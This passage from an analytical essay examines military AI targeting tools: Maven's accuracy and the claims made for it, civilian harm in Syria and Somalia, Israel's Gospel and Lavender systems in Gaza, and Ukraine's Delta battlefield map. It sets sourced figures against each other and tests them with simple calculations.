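An officer who approves a strike needs to know when someone last confirmed what was at the coordinates. The details Manson lists for a white dot include no date. Palantir promises a "live, synchronized view" in its documentation, but that can only be true of live sources. A map may show a drone image from ten seconds ago next to a building that an analyst classified ten years ago.

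Users can switch between sensor types without leaving the platform, which suggests that they can trace at least some objects to their source. Public descriptions do not make clear whether the age of each record appears automatically, only on request, or not at all for some feeds. This matters under time pressure, because few people with three minutes per target will open a second window for each one. Former officials have blamed old, human-curated data in Maven for the strike on an Iranian school in February 2026.

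A confidence score does not solve this problem. In 2021 a US Air Force general described an experimental targeting model, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90 per cent. The developers had given it the wrong training data. A model can also correctly identify a military headquarters in a picture, with high confidence, when the picture is out of date.

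### Twenty people and two thousand

The most repeated claim about Maven is that it let 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco's 2024 report, which states that roughly 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps targeting cell matched the performance of the cell that handled time-critical targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

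The report gives no footnote or method for the comparison and does not define "performance", which could mean speed, volume, accuracy or some mixture. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The team worked under an agreement with the corps and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and the corps supplied data from the system, so it provided much of the evidence for its own success. The report was meant to explain how the Army had developed the software, and the team deliberately left out operational details.

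Later works have made the claim stronger without adding evidence. The wording has changed from a cell that "benefitted from" 2,000 people to work that "required" 2,000. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and cite only the 2024 report, while CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

Records from 2003 suggest what the older cell was doing. According to Orban's Air Force article from the time, *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, the cell worked in the air operations centre on the Arabian Peninsula and watched an area about 500 miles by 700. Air Force Magazine (2003) counted attacks on 156 time-sensitive targets and 686 other dynamic targets, which together come to fewer than 30 a day over about a month of fighting. The magazine counted nearly 19,900 strikes in all, so if the 2,000 people include everyone in the operations centre, most of them were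 probably supporting other attacks.

The older cell had to identify targets correctly as well as process them quickly. Of the 156 time-sensitive targets, 102 were in the weapons of mass destruction category, but inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq.

This kind of error does not show up in an exercise, where the organisers choose the practice targets and know the right answers, and no civilians live nearby. In a real war, enemies hide, move and jam signals, and the staff get tired. Organisers can measure mistakes exactly in an exercise, which is not possible in war, but Probasco's report contains no error rates.

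The figure of 20 also leaves out people who work elsewhere. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and some interviewees put the number at 70. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, people might have to label 10,000 images to train a single algorithm. Part of the work of the 2,000 has moved from the headquarters to the people who prepare the software. The saving can still be enormous, since one model can serve many units, but it is smaller than a hundredfold cut in labour.

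Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 war, and that in 2026 one person did the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. This would be a gain of at least 1,200 times per person, compared with the hundredfold gain in Probasco's report. The two claims concern different tasks, as Sankar was describing advance planning and Probasco fleeting targets. Both support the conclusion that the software saves a great deal of clerical labour, but neither measures how well people choose targets with it.

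### How well the software recognises objects

The early models were crude. Manson told Democracy Now! that in one case Microsoft found it too hard to separate types of object and reduced its categories to "people" and "vehicles". Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but the two might differ by as few as three pixels on the screen. One of the project's aims was to distinguish fighters from children, and the label "person" could not help with that.

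The most detailed public figures on Maven's accuracy date from 2024. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published that year, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models also did worse in unfamiliar places. According to *Point, click, destroy*, some that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow dust.

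Even with its lower accuracy, the software may find more targets than analysts in a war that produces far more video than anyone can watch. Suppose that "accuracy" means the share of real targets found, and that a day's footage contains 100 of them. Software that searches all the footage at 60 per cent accuracy finds 60. Analysts working at 84 per cent who have time for only half the footage find 42. They would need to watch more than 71 per cent of it to find more than the software.

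The calculation leaves out false alarms, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show how many errors are false alarms and how many are missed objects. The difference matters to a reviewer because missing forty launchers leaves the enemy better armed, while mislabeling forty buses as launchers puts civilians at risk unless someone catches the mistake.

The 2024 figures are out of date. Image recognition has improved, developers have retrained the Maven models, and CSIS writes that by all accounts the system performs dramatically better than it did in the 2023 and 2024 exercises. But CSIS gives no new recognition rate, and articles in 2026 still quote the 2024 numbers. The older results still show that a rate measured in one landscape may not hold in the next, a problem that retraining has not removed.

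### Civilian harm in Syria and Somalia

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, describes an early use of Maven that came to light only years later. In October 2019, American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

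A survivor named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The strike killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The software may have correctly identified a vehicle, but people decided it was hostile, during a raid and just after it had appeared. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, has said that "a commander somewhere" will ultimately answer for any lethal strike, but nobody has publicly done so in this case.

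One incident cannot show whether AI made such deaths more common, so Shabibi turned to Somalia, where American forces had been attacking the armed group al-Shabaab for over a decade. In *Maven's dawn*, the version on Airwars' own site, Shabibi (2026) follows Manson in dating the software's arrival at the Baledogle air base to December 2017. The investigation compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the Airwars figures, which can be used to calculate deaths per strike.

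| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths match the rise in strikes and the other 19 match the rise in deaths per strike. The rise in deaths per strike rests on small numbers, because one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine strikes. A few very deadly attacks could change the rate considerably.

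An increase in strikes is consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets faster, but other things changed at nearly the same time. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for attacks there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. Each of these changes could increase both the number of strikes and the risk of each one.

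Later years suggest that policy had a strong effect of its own. Common Dreams, citing Antiwar.com's count, reports 63 American air strikes in Somalia in 2019 and 51 in all four years of Joe Biden's presidency. Strikes in Somalia fell under Biden even as Maven spread through the armed forces, then reached a new annual record after Trump returned to office.

The casualty data also have limits. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, so the later period may combine the work of two organisations. Official figures are no more reliable. In early 2020 US Africa Command accepted responsibility for only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child. The Intercept (2020) obtained internal documents showing that the command had tracked reports of at least 18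 civilians killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

The Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Shabibi therefore calls it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about the role of AI from a large sample. Shabibi states more firmly that there is no evidence of the reduction in harm that advocates had promised. That is a fair reading of the Somali record, but the same secrecy would also hide a benefit. If Maven had prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more, the totals could look the same.

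Defenders of the system expected it to protect civilians. Cukor argued that American forces had plenty of firepower but too little knowledge of where to direct it, and that better information would reduce mistakes. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was "critical" to protecting civilians in war. Cukor's argument is plausible for a fixed number of strikes, since a commander who can see more should make fewer errors. It is weaker if better information leads commanders to order many more strikes, because total harm can then rise even if each strike is safer. Testing the argument would require using the Pentagon's own records to compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes made without it under the same rules.

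## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza: deciding by threshold

Secrecy is less of an obstacle in Gaza's case because Israeli soldiers and intelligence officers have told reporters much about how their military chose targets there. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took roughly 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day. Two programs supplied many of the targets. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

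Officers still approved the strikes, but much of the outcome followed from earlier general decisions about which people counted as targets, what score was high enough, and how many civilians one strike was allowed to kill.

### What the two programs produce

+972 Magazine's November 2023 investigation, *A mass assassination factory*, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They said Gospel's recommended targets include the private homes of suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. One member of the targeting staff said they worked from a checklist and felt that their superiors judged them by the number of targets.

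Dwoskin (2024), writing for The Washington Post, reported in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* that Gospel combines the results of hundreds of algorithms. One searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging, and cut a week's work to 30 minutes.

Gospel's output also depended on what officers had agreed to count as a target. In the first five days of the war, the military classed 1,329 of its 2,687 targets as "power targets", a category that includes residential towers and public buildings. Sources told +972 Magazine that the attacks on them were meant to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, and that in earlier campaigns a tower qualified if half a floor had some link to the group. The air force said that each of these attacks had a legitimate military target.

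Lavender probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Developers give the software data on people they already believe to be militants and leave everyone else unlabelled. The software finds features that these people share, then scores the rest of the population by resemblance. Changing phones often, moving house or belonging to a chat group with a known militant can all raise a score. The scores therefore depend heavily on whom the developers choose as examples. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that the developers had included civil defence workers among the examples, which made the software more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

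A third program, "Where's Daddy?", tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when one of them seems to have arrived home.

### Orders that came before the list

In earlier wars, Israeli officers attacked only senior commanders in their homes, and researched each one at length. Abraham (2024) reported in *Lavender*, a second +972 investigation based on accounts from six intelligence officers, that the military now made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, regardless of rank. Intelligence staff had not routinely tracked junior members, so they used software to find them.

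*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, adds the written orders, which reporters verified with officers familiar with them. Together, the two accounts give a sequence of general decisions.

| Decision | When | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-ranking officers may strike the lowest-ranking fighters and risk up to 20 civilian deaths each time | 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Kingsley |
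| All strikes together may endanger up to 500 civilians a day | 8 October, withdrawn two days later | Kingsley |
| Officers may adopt Lavender's list without examining the intelligence behind it | About two weeks into the war | Abraham |
| The score needed to mark someone goes up or down | Repeatedly | Abraham |
| Endangering more than 10 civilians to strike a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat needs special permission | 5 November | Kingsley |

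The target's rank also tended to determine which weapon the military used. Three of Abraham's sources said that, to save expensive munitions, the military used only unguided bombs on the junior suspects Lavender had marked. These bombs usually destroyed the whole house.

Politicians wanted more strikes than the old procedures could support. *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Told that the air force had hit 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the military did not have 5,000 approved targets. The air force then used up much of its existing list within days. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. described the effect on Lavender, saying that on days when too few people scored highly enough, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

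### Thirty-seven thousand names

The three best-known figures about Lavender all come from Abraham's investigation. The software marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found 90 per cent of them correctly identified, after which the military authorised general use of the list. B. then spent about 20 seconds on each name. Applied to the whole list, these figures give

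wrongly marked people = 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

review time = 37,000 × 20 seconds ≈ 206 hours

Ten people could finish that much reviewing in two long working days. Each of the three numbers needs some care, though.

The 37,000 figure is the number of people marked as potential targets, not the number Israel attacked or killed. B. described it as a peak.

The accuracy of the error rate depends on the sample. If the staff checked 300 names, the usual margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way, so between roughly 2,400 and 5,000 people would have been wrongly marked. It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", and in another that the remaining 10 per cent did not belong to its military wing. Many people work for Hamas's government without fighting, so if any affiliation counted as correct, the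 list would include more than 3,700 non-fighters.

+972 Magazine gives an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list contained 33,300 militants. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, so both figures could be right, but only if the software had found nearly every member of both groups. More probably, the definition of a militant had widened or the error rate on the full list was above 10 per cent.

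The 20-second figure comes from one officer, B., who was describing checks on junior suspects. In that time B. checked whether the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said the most common mistake happened when a militant gave his phone to his son, his brother or another man. The check could not catch these mistakes, however long the reviewer listened, because the new user was also male.

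### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble the known militants less closely, so the error rate should be higher among the new names than among the old ones. In the table below, the middle row uses Abraham's figures and the other two use invented ones.

| Threshold | People marked | Share wrong | Wrongly marked | Share wrong among the added names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
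| High | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | – |
| Middle | 37,000 | 10% | 3,700 | 16% |
| Low | 50,000 | 16% | 8,000 | 33% |

Lowering the threshold from the middle row to the low one makes the list about a third longer and more than doubles the number of people on it by mistake. An officer who still relied on the sample's 10 per cent error rate would expect 5,000 errors when there would be 8,000. An error rate sampled at one threshold is a poor estimate of the rate at another, so each change of threshold requires a new sample.

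The real error rates at different thresholds are not public, but B.'s account fits the pattern. B. said that when officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began to return police officers and civil defence workers.

The size of the population matters here, as it did with Patriot and the friendly flights over Iraq. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, nearly all of them civilians, so 3,700 mistakes amount to only about one civilian in 600.

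### The limit on civilian deaths

Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war, officers could kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior suspect. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again, which doesn't quite match the orders that Kingsley describes. Practice may have differed between units. Before the war, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt.

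Officers could obey the limit per strike every time while the total number of deaths rose almost without restriction. If 15 to 20 people had died for each of the 37,000 names, the total would have been between 555,000 and 740,000, up to a third of Gaza's population. The military never killed on that scale, and nobody has suggested that officers planned to use the full allowance every time. The daily cap of 500 deaths did restrict the total, since 25 strikes at the full allowance would have reached it. Military officials called the cap a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might have read it as a quota.

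Ben Daniel argues that approving attacks one at a time reveals almost nothing about the overall result, and also calls the campaign a genocide that AI made possible. Israel is accused of genocide at the International Court of Justice and says it complies with international law. The argument about approvals does not depend on the court's ruling.

Officers compared the limit with an estimate, and the estimate was often crude. According to Kingsley, the military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to judge what share of residents remained in each. It then usually assumed that any given building had emptied at the same rate:

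estimated occupants = pre-war residents × share of the sector's residents still present

On 16 November 2023 Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City. It said it was targeting a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. If a quarter of the neighbourhood remained, the formula would give four people, which is within even a limit of five. But dozens of relatives had moved in. Two surviving brothers counted 52 people in the house and at least 42 dead.

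A soldier described a similar tool to The Washington Post. It showed a green light for buildings at 25 per cent occupancy or less, which staff could pass to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the tool did not count children without phones or people whose phones had no power. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed after a strike, so almost nobody could find out how wrong the estimates had been.

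### Seconds or hours of review

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this in a statement to the Guardian. On several points, its account and the two journalistic accounts are unlikely to all be true of the same unit in the same week.

| | Abraham's sources | IDF | The Washington Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | "Simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence | A program that scores how likely a person is to be a militant |
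| Checks on a junior suspect | Confirm that the target is male | An analyst independently verifies every target | Two pieces of human intelligence, later one, and at times only that the target is male |
| Time for each target | About 20 seconds | No figure | Three minutes to five hours |
| Civilian deaths allowed | A fixed number for the whole class | Assessed separately for each target | About 15 for a low-level member, according to the group Breaking the Silence |

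The IDF's claim that it has no system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" is hard to accept. In a 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that did this and said staff "rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes the software was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

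The military's claim about verification may accurately describe the rules, but at least eight officers told Kingsley that the amount of checking varied from unit to unit. Some officers confirmed that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas, while three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The military replied that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test any of these claims without access to the systems.

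### Hurried reviewers or an accepted error rate

Kahn and colleagues, citing the Washington Post investigation, judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect" and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.

The first half of this claim goes further than the evidence. The Post reported reviews lasting from three minutes to five hours, but it also reported that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's output, and that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male. One person said that staff had halved the work at the start of the war and that this was acceptable in wartime, but "then they sometimes cut all the work".

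The second half has much better support, including from Abraham's own sources. B. said the check shrank to a few seconds after officers concluded that the software was usually right. Another source said officers treated mistakes "statistically".

Staffing is another reason to doubt that haste was the main cause. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the military's "target factory" early in the war, according to the Post, and the military said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. If only 30 of those soldiers had vetted targets, each working twelve hours a day, they would have had 50 minutes per target struck. The historian Adam Raz calculated a peak of roughly two targets a minute. Even at that rate all day, the 30 would have had seven and a half minutes per target. These averages leave out the targets that reviewers rejected, and seven officials and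 soldiers told Kingsley that they often lacked the time or resources for close surveillance. Still, a shortage of reviewers does not by itself explain a 20-second check.

The difference affects who made the decision. If reviewers were supposed to examine the intelligence but lacked the time, they share responsibility for the error with whoever set the workload, and more staff would reduce it. If the rule was to accept any male who scored above the threshold, a reviewer who followed it perfectly would still have passed nearly all the wrongly marked men. In that case, the officer who approved the list two weeks into the war had, in effect, accepted those deaths in advance. Calling this automation bias would also be misleading, because the military had measured the accuracy and judged it good enough.

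B. defended that decision. Everyone in the unit had lost someone on 7 October, and B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This argument is serious because angry people also make mistakes. Testing it would require the error rate of human analysts working under the same pressure without Lavender. The argument also applies only to errors per target, and human analysts could never have produced a list of 37,000 targets.

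Senior commanders did not make all the general decisions either. On a day when attacks had slowed, one of Abraham's sources added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system without asking anyone. The source later thought that someone higher up should perhaps have made such a serious decision. Analysts could click through to the data behind a prediction, but former officials told The Washington Post that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from those of human sources.

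### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work has added witnesses and legal analysis, but much of it rests on the same kind of testimony. In their documentary *NAZA*, named after the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, Abraham and Szor (2026) argue that the killing of civilians was calculated and intentional. The film features 24 intelligence and military insiders, according to Sight and Sound's *NAZA*, four times as many as the 2024 investigation of Lavender. But Abraham made both, so the film is not independent confirmation.

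*Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026) is an interview with Woodcock, a lawyer, and Rehak, a computer scientist, about their research paper on Lavender. They stress that the software operates long before any attack. Its results pass into other systems that coordinate and schedule strikes. They conclude that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law of war. They rely on published journalism for information about the data behind the scores, so their legal argument depends on the accuracy of those reports.

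The number of dead is now less disputed. Ben Daniel writes that Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 in January. The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, and neither total shows how many people died because of a Lavender score.

Few people have been held accountable for these deaths. By December 2024, Kingsley could find only two officers the military had dismissed over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and nobody had been charged. Owen (2026), in *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since the war began.

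## Delta in Ukraine: which level of command decides

Israeli commanders decided much of the air campaign in Gaza with a few general orders, whereas Ukraine's armed forces use software mostly to pass sightings of individual objects between units. When a drone crew, a battalion and the General Staff can all see the same enemy howitzer on a map, any of them could decide what to do about it.

Some people who study command expect such a map to move decisions down the chain of command, because a junior unit that can see the wider picture does not have to wait for headquarters. Others expect it to move decisions up, because a general who can watch a squad on live video will be tempted to direct it.

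### Three programs and their users

Delta is a digital map of the war that runs in a web browser and on phones. Volunteers from Aerorozvidka, who began flying reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in 2014, built it because sightings reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and by then the target had often gone, according to the New York Times report *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026). The army resisted Delta for years and kept using paper maps. The Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023, and an August 2025 order made it the military's only operational tool for exchanging data, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (2025). Germany is now preparing to become the first NATO country to use Delta, though without access to Ukraine's combat data, according to *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*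 (Mukhina, 2026).

Soldiers enter most of the data in Delta. In late 2024 they were reporting more than 600,000 enemy objects a month, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* Each record includes a label, an image and the name of its source, so a user can ask the person who saw the object. What users see depends on their level of command, and the owner of a video stream decides who may watch it.

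Two other programs, Kropyva and GIS Arta, began closer to the artillery crews. Kropyva, a map application popular with artillery units, exchanges data with Delta, though CSIS notes that the two are not fully integrated. In GIS Arta, artillery units mark themselves as available, and an algorithm assigns the mission based on the target's type, position and range, according to *Uber for Artillery*. The 2022 trade-magazine article *Ukraine Conflict* explained that this suited an army with fewer guns because scattered crews could fire from several directions and leave before the Russians fired back.

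### From a drone's video to the first shell

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the mission supporting Ukraine's forces, describes how a sighting reaches a local commander. An operator watches thirty live drone feeds, chosen from a larger pool. Avengers, an AI program, searches the connected video in the background and flags a probable vehicle in another crew's feed. The operator checks the picture and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or just "unknown". Once the operator publishes the record, other authorised users nearby can see it. The local commander already has authority to attack in that area and picks a weapon.

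| Step | Who does it | What software contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Find the object | Drone crew or video operator | AI flags probable vehicles and equipment |
| Label and publish it | Operator or duty officer | Delta shows the record to nearby units |
| Decide to attack | Commander responsible for the area | The object's history, with earlier sightings and strikes |
| Choose a weapon | Commander or artillery staff | GIS Arta can match the target with a gun |
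| Hit the target | Gun crew or drone pilot | Some drones track a chosen target in the last seconds |

People still do much of this work. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says that Avengers identifies 70 per cent of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. People have to find the rest. In September 2024 the program was detecting about 12,000 items a week, or roughly 51,000 a month, less than a tenth of the number that soldiers were reporting at about the same time. The software's share has probably grown since.

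The best-sourced times come from a battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps. He told Méheut and Konovalova that at least 20 minutes used to pass between a unit's report of an enemy position and the first artillery rounds, and that it now takes three to five. This is one officer's estimate, and other outlets have overstated it. NV's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied the artillery figure to drones and measured the time from detection instead of from the report. An official's claim that the time fell from 72 hours to two minutes compares different things, because the 72 hours covered only detecting a target and relaying the data, according to *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*.

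Physics sets a limit on further savings. A 155mm shell fired at a target 25 km away is in the air for 75 seconds, according to RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. Subtracting the flight gives the time that people and software use:

- Before: 20 minutes − 75 seconds = 18 minutes 45 seconds
- Now: 3 to 5 minutes − 75 seconds = 1 minute 45 seconds to 3 minutes 45 seconds

At that range, the time needed to read the report, decide, choose a gun and aim it has fallen by at least 80 per cent. AI detection explains little of this drop, because the officer's timing starts after somebody has found the target. More of it probably comes from replacing radio calls with a shared record and letting a nearby commander approve the strike.

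### Strikes: authority moves down

Andreasen found that Ukrainian forces delegate much of the authority to attack to the lowest level able to act. Higher headquarters still set priorities, boundaries and restrictions. They can watch and redirect the effort, but they no longer relay every message. His account is partly advocacy, because he wants the US Army to buy Delta.

Other observers agree about the direction of change but give a different cause. An American adviser writes in *Distributed Combat Power* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that Ukrainian squads and platoons now find and strike targets with their own drones, and pass a target up through Delta when they cannot hit it themselves. In this account, authority moved down in proportion to the supply of cheap equipment, so a platoon with a map but no drones would still have to ask someone else to fire. Scarce assets such as aircraft remain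 under central control.

In *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, Watling (2025) studied some of the most successful Ukrainian units and concluded that the kind of control a brigade headquarters exercises has moved down one level. This is partly because there is more to coordinate. An attack by one company may need a battalion's worth of drones, jammers, artillery and engineers to support it, and someone close to the fighting has to coordinate them.

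At a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, about ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta with them, and their side eliminated two battalions in a day of simulated fighting, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. Delta's contribution is hard to separate from that of the Ukrainians' years of combat experience, which their opponents lacked.

Technology does not decentralise an army that prefers central control. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026), a US Army War College study of the war in 2024, reports that AI tools helped Ukrainian units at Bakhmut act on their own initiative. Russian forces also had AI tools and drones, but their centralised command held them back.

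### Positions: orders from the top

Ukraine's high command tightly controlled other decisions. Kyrylenko and Romanenko (2025) reported that June in *Micromanagement by General Staff and Commander-in-Chief Syrskyi is hindering effective command* that the General Staff was sending out coordinates for individual squad positions. Their anonymous military source called this the task of "a platoon commander at most". The orders warned that anyone who put the squad elsewhere would face criminal liability.

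Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, made a similar complaint about General Oleksandr Syrskyi after losing his own job in 2026, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine's military shake-up is really a fight over how to win* (2026). Fedorov was Syrskyi's rival, but the accusation matches earlier reports from soldiers. The Kyiv Independent's *New Commander-in-Chief Drapatyi faces a manpower mess of Syrskyi's making* (2026) adds that some commanders claimed to hold positions where they had no infantry left. A commander who admitted losing a position could be prosecuted or given an impossible order to retake it. If such reports go onto a shared map, every level of command sees the same false information.

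President Volodymyr Zelensky replaced Syrskyi with Mykhailo Drapatyi in July 2026. None of these accounts blames Delta for the interference, and the Kyiv Independent attributes it to a Soviet-style command culture that is much older than the software.

Roger McDermott, a specialist in Russian military strategy, does link senior officers' overreach to technology in the Modern War Institute's *Drones have changed the battlefield. They have not solved the command problem*. A brigade commander can now watch on live video what once only a platoon or company commander would have seen, and can send instructions almost instantly. McDermott's detailed evidence, however, comes from 1915, when a Russian division headquarters reprimanded Aleksandr Svechin, a regimental commander, for disobeying an order that had reached him hours after the situation changed. Senior officers evidently overreached before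 live video existed, though video may make it easier.

The clearest case of troops being directed by live video is at a much lower level of command. Watling found that Ukrainian company command posts normally watch their infantry by drone and coordinate their movement. Russian command posts go further, tracking groups of two to five soldiers from the air and guiding them by radio to a hiding place.

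Both predictions therefore have some support from the same army in the same years, but for different kinds of decision. Only someone close to the fight can act in time against a vehicle in the open, which may be gone in five minutes, whereas a squad may hold a position for weeks, long enough for the General Staff to write an order about it. The history of the war fits this explanation, since a slower front gives headquarters more time to interfere. In a separate article, CEPA describes junior commanders exploiting gaps in the Russian lines near Kharkiv in 2022 without waiting for approval, and later complaints that top-down habits returned after the front stabilised.

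### When the link fails

Delta stores its data on servers abroad, which protects the data from Russian missiles but makes users depend on the internet. Ukrainian units rely heavily on Starlink satellites for the connection. The head of a Ukrainian technology charity told CEPA that Delta and Kropyva "can work offline". However, a disconnected phone cannot receive new sightings, so a commander who loses the link has to judge which symbols on the map are still accurate.

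Jamming also affects the weapons, including those of the side doing the jamming. In the planned attacks that Watling describes, Ukrainian units jam heavily just before the assault to keep Russian drones away, and this interferes with the radio links to their own drones. Unguided artillery then becomes more useful, because gunners have already worked out how to hit known enemy positions and a shell needs no signal once fired. Jamming thus moves part of the decision earlier. Officers carry out fire that they planned while drone surveillance was still available, rather than choosing among fresh sightings on a screen.

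Junior leaders also have more to decide in these conditions. Small Wars Journal reports that drone teams survey the radio frequencies before an operation and reconfigure their equipment around the jamming. McDermott argues that an army whose subordinates are used to detailed instructions will be paralysed when the instructions stop arriving. Threatening officers with prosecution for moving a squad prepares them poorly to act without instructions.

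### What remains for the subordinate to judge

Software that supplies both the picture of the battlefield and the options could reduce a subordinate's freedom under mission command to approving a suggestion. Ukraine is moving some way in this direction, as commanders will soon be able to test SPECTR, an AI chat assistant linked to Delta, when planning attacks. Ukraine's defence AI chief expects the advantage to go to the side whose system has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions" (Hunder, 2026, *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare*). Rejecting such a proposal may take courage, because it may leave a record that could be held against a lieutenant if the attack fails.

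Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay reply in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes human judgment more important. They distinguish prediction, which means filling in missing information, from judgment, which means deciding what matters and how much. As AI makes predictions easier to produce and more plentiful, the other ingredients of a decision, including good data and judgment, become more valuable.

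An invented example shows the difference. Software gives an 80 per cent chance that a shape under some trees is a howitzer. An officer should fire if

chance of a howitzer × value of destroying it > cost of firing

Suppose the officer values destroying the howitzer at 10 and puts the expected loss from firing, including the risk of revealing the officer's own gun, at 5. The left side is 80 per cent of 10, or 8, which is more than 5, so the officer fires. If the officer's gun must cover an infantry withdrawal in an hour, the expected loss might rise to 9, and the officer should wait. A better algorithm improves the 80 per cent but cannot supply the other two numbers unless somebody has told it about the withdrawal and how much it matters.

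Ukrainian gun crews already make a judgment of this kind. According to Watling, they check for enemy drones overhead and fire only if they believe nobody is watching, unless a superior orders them to fire anyway.

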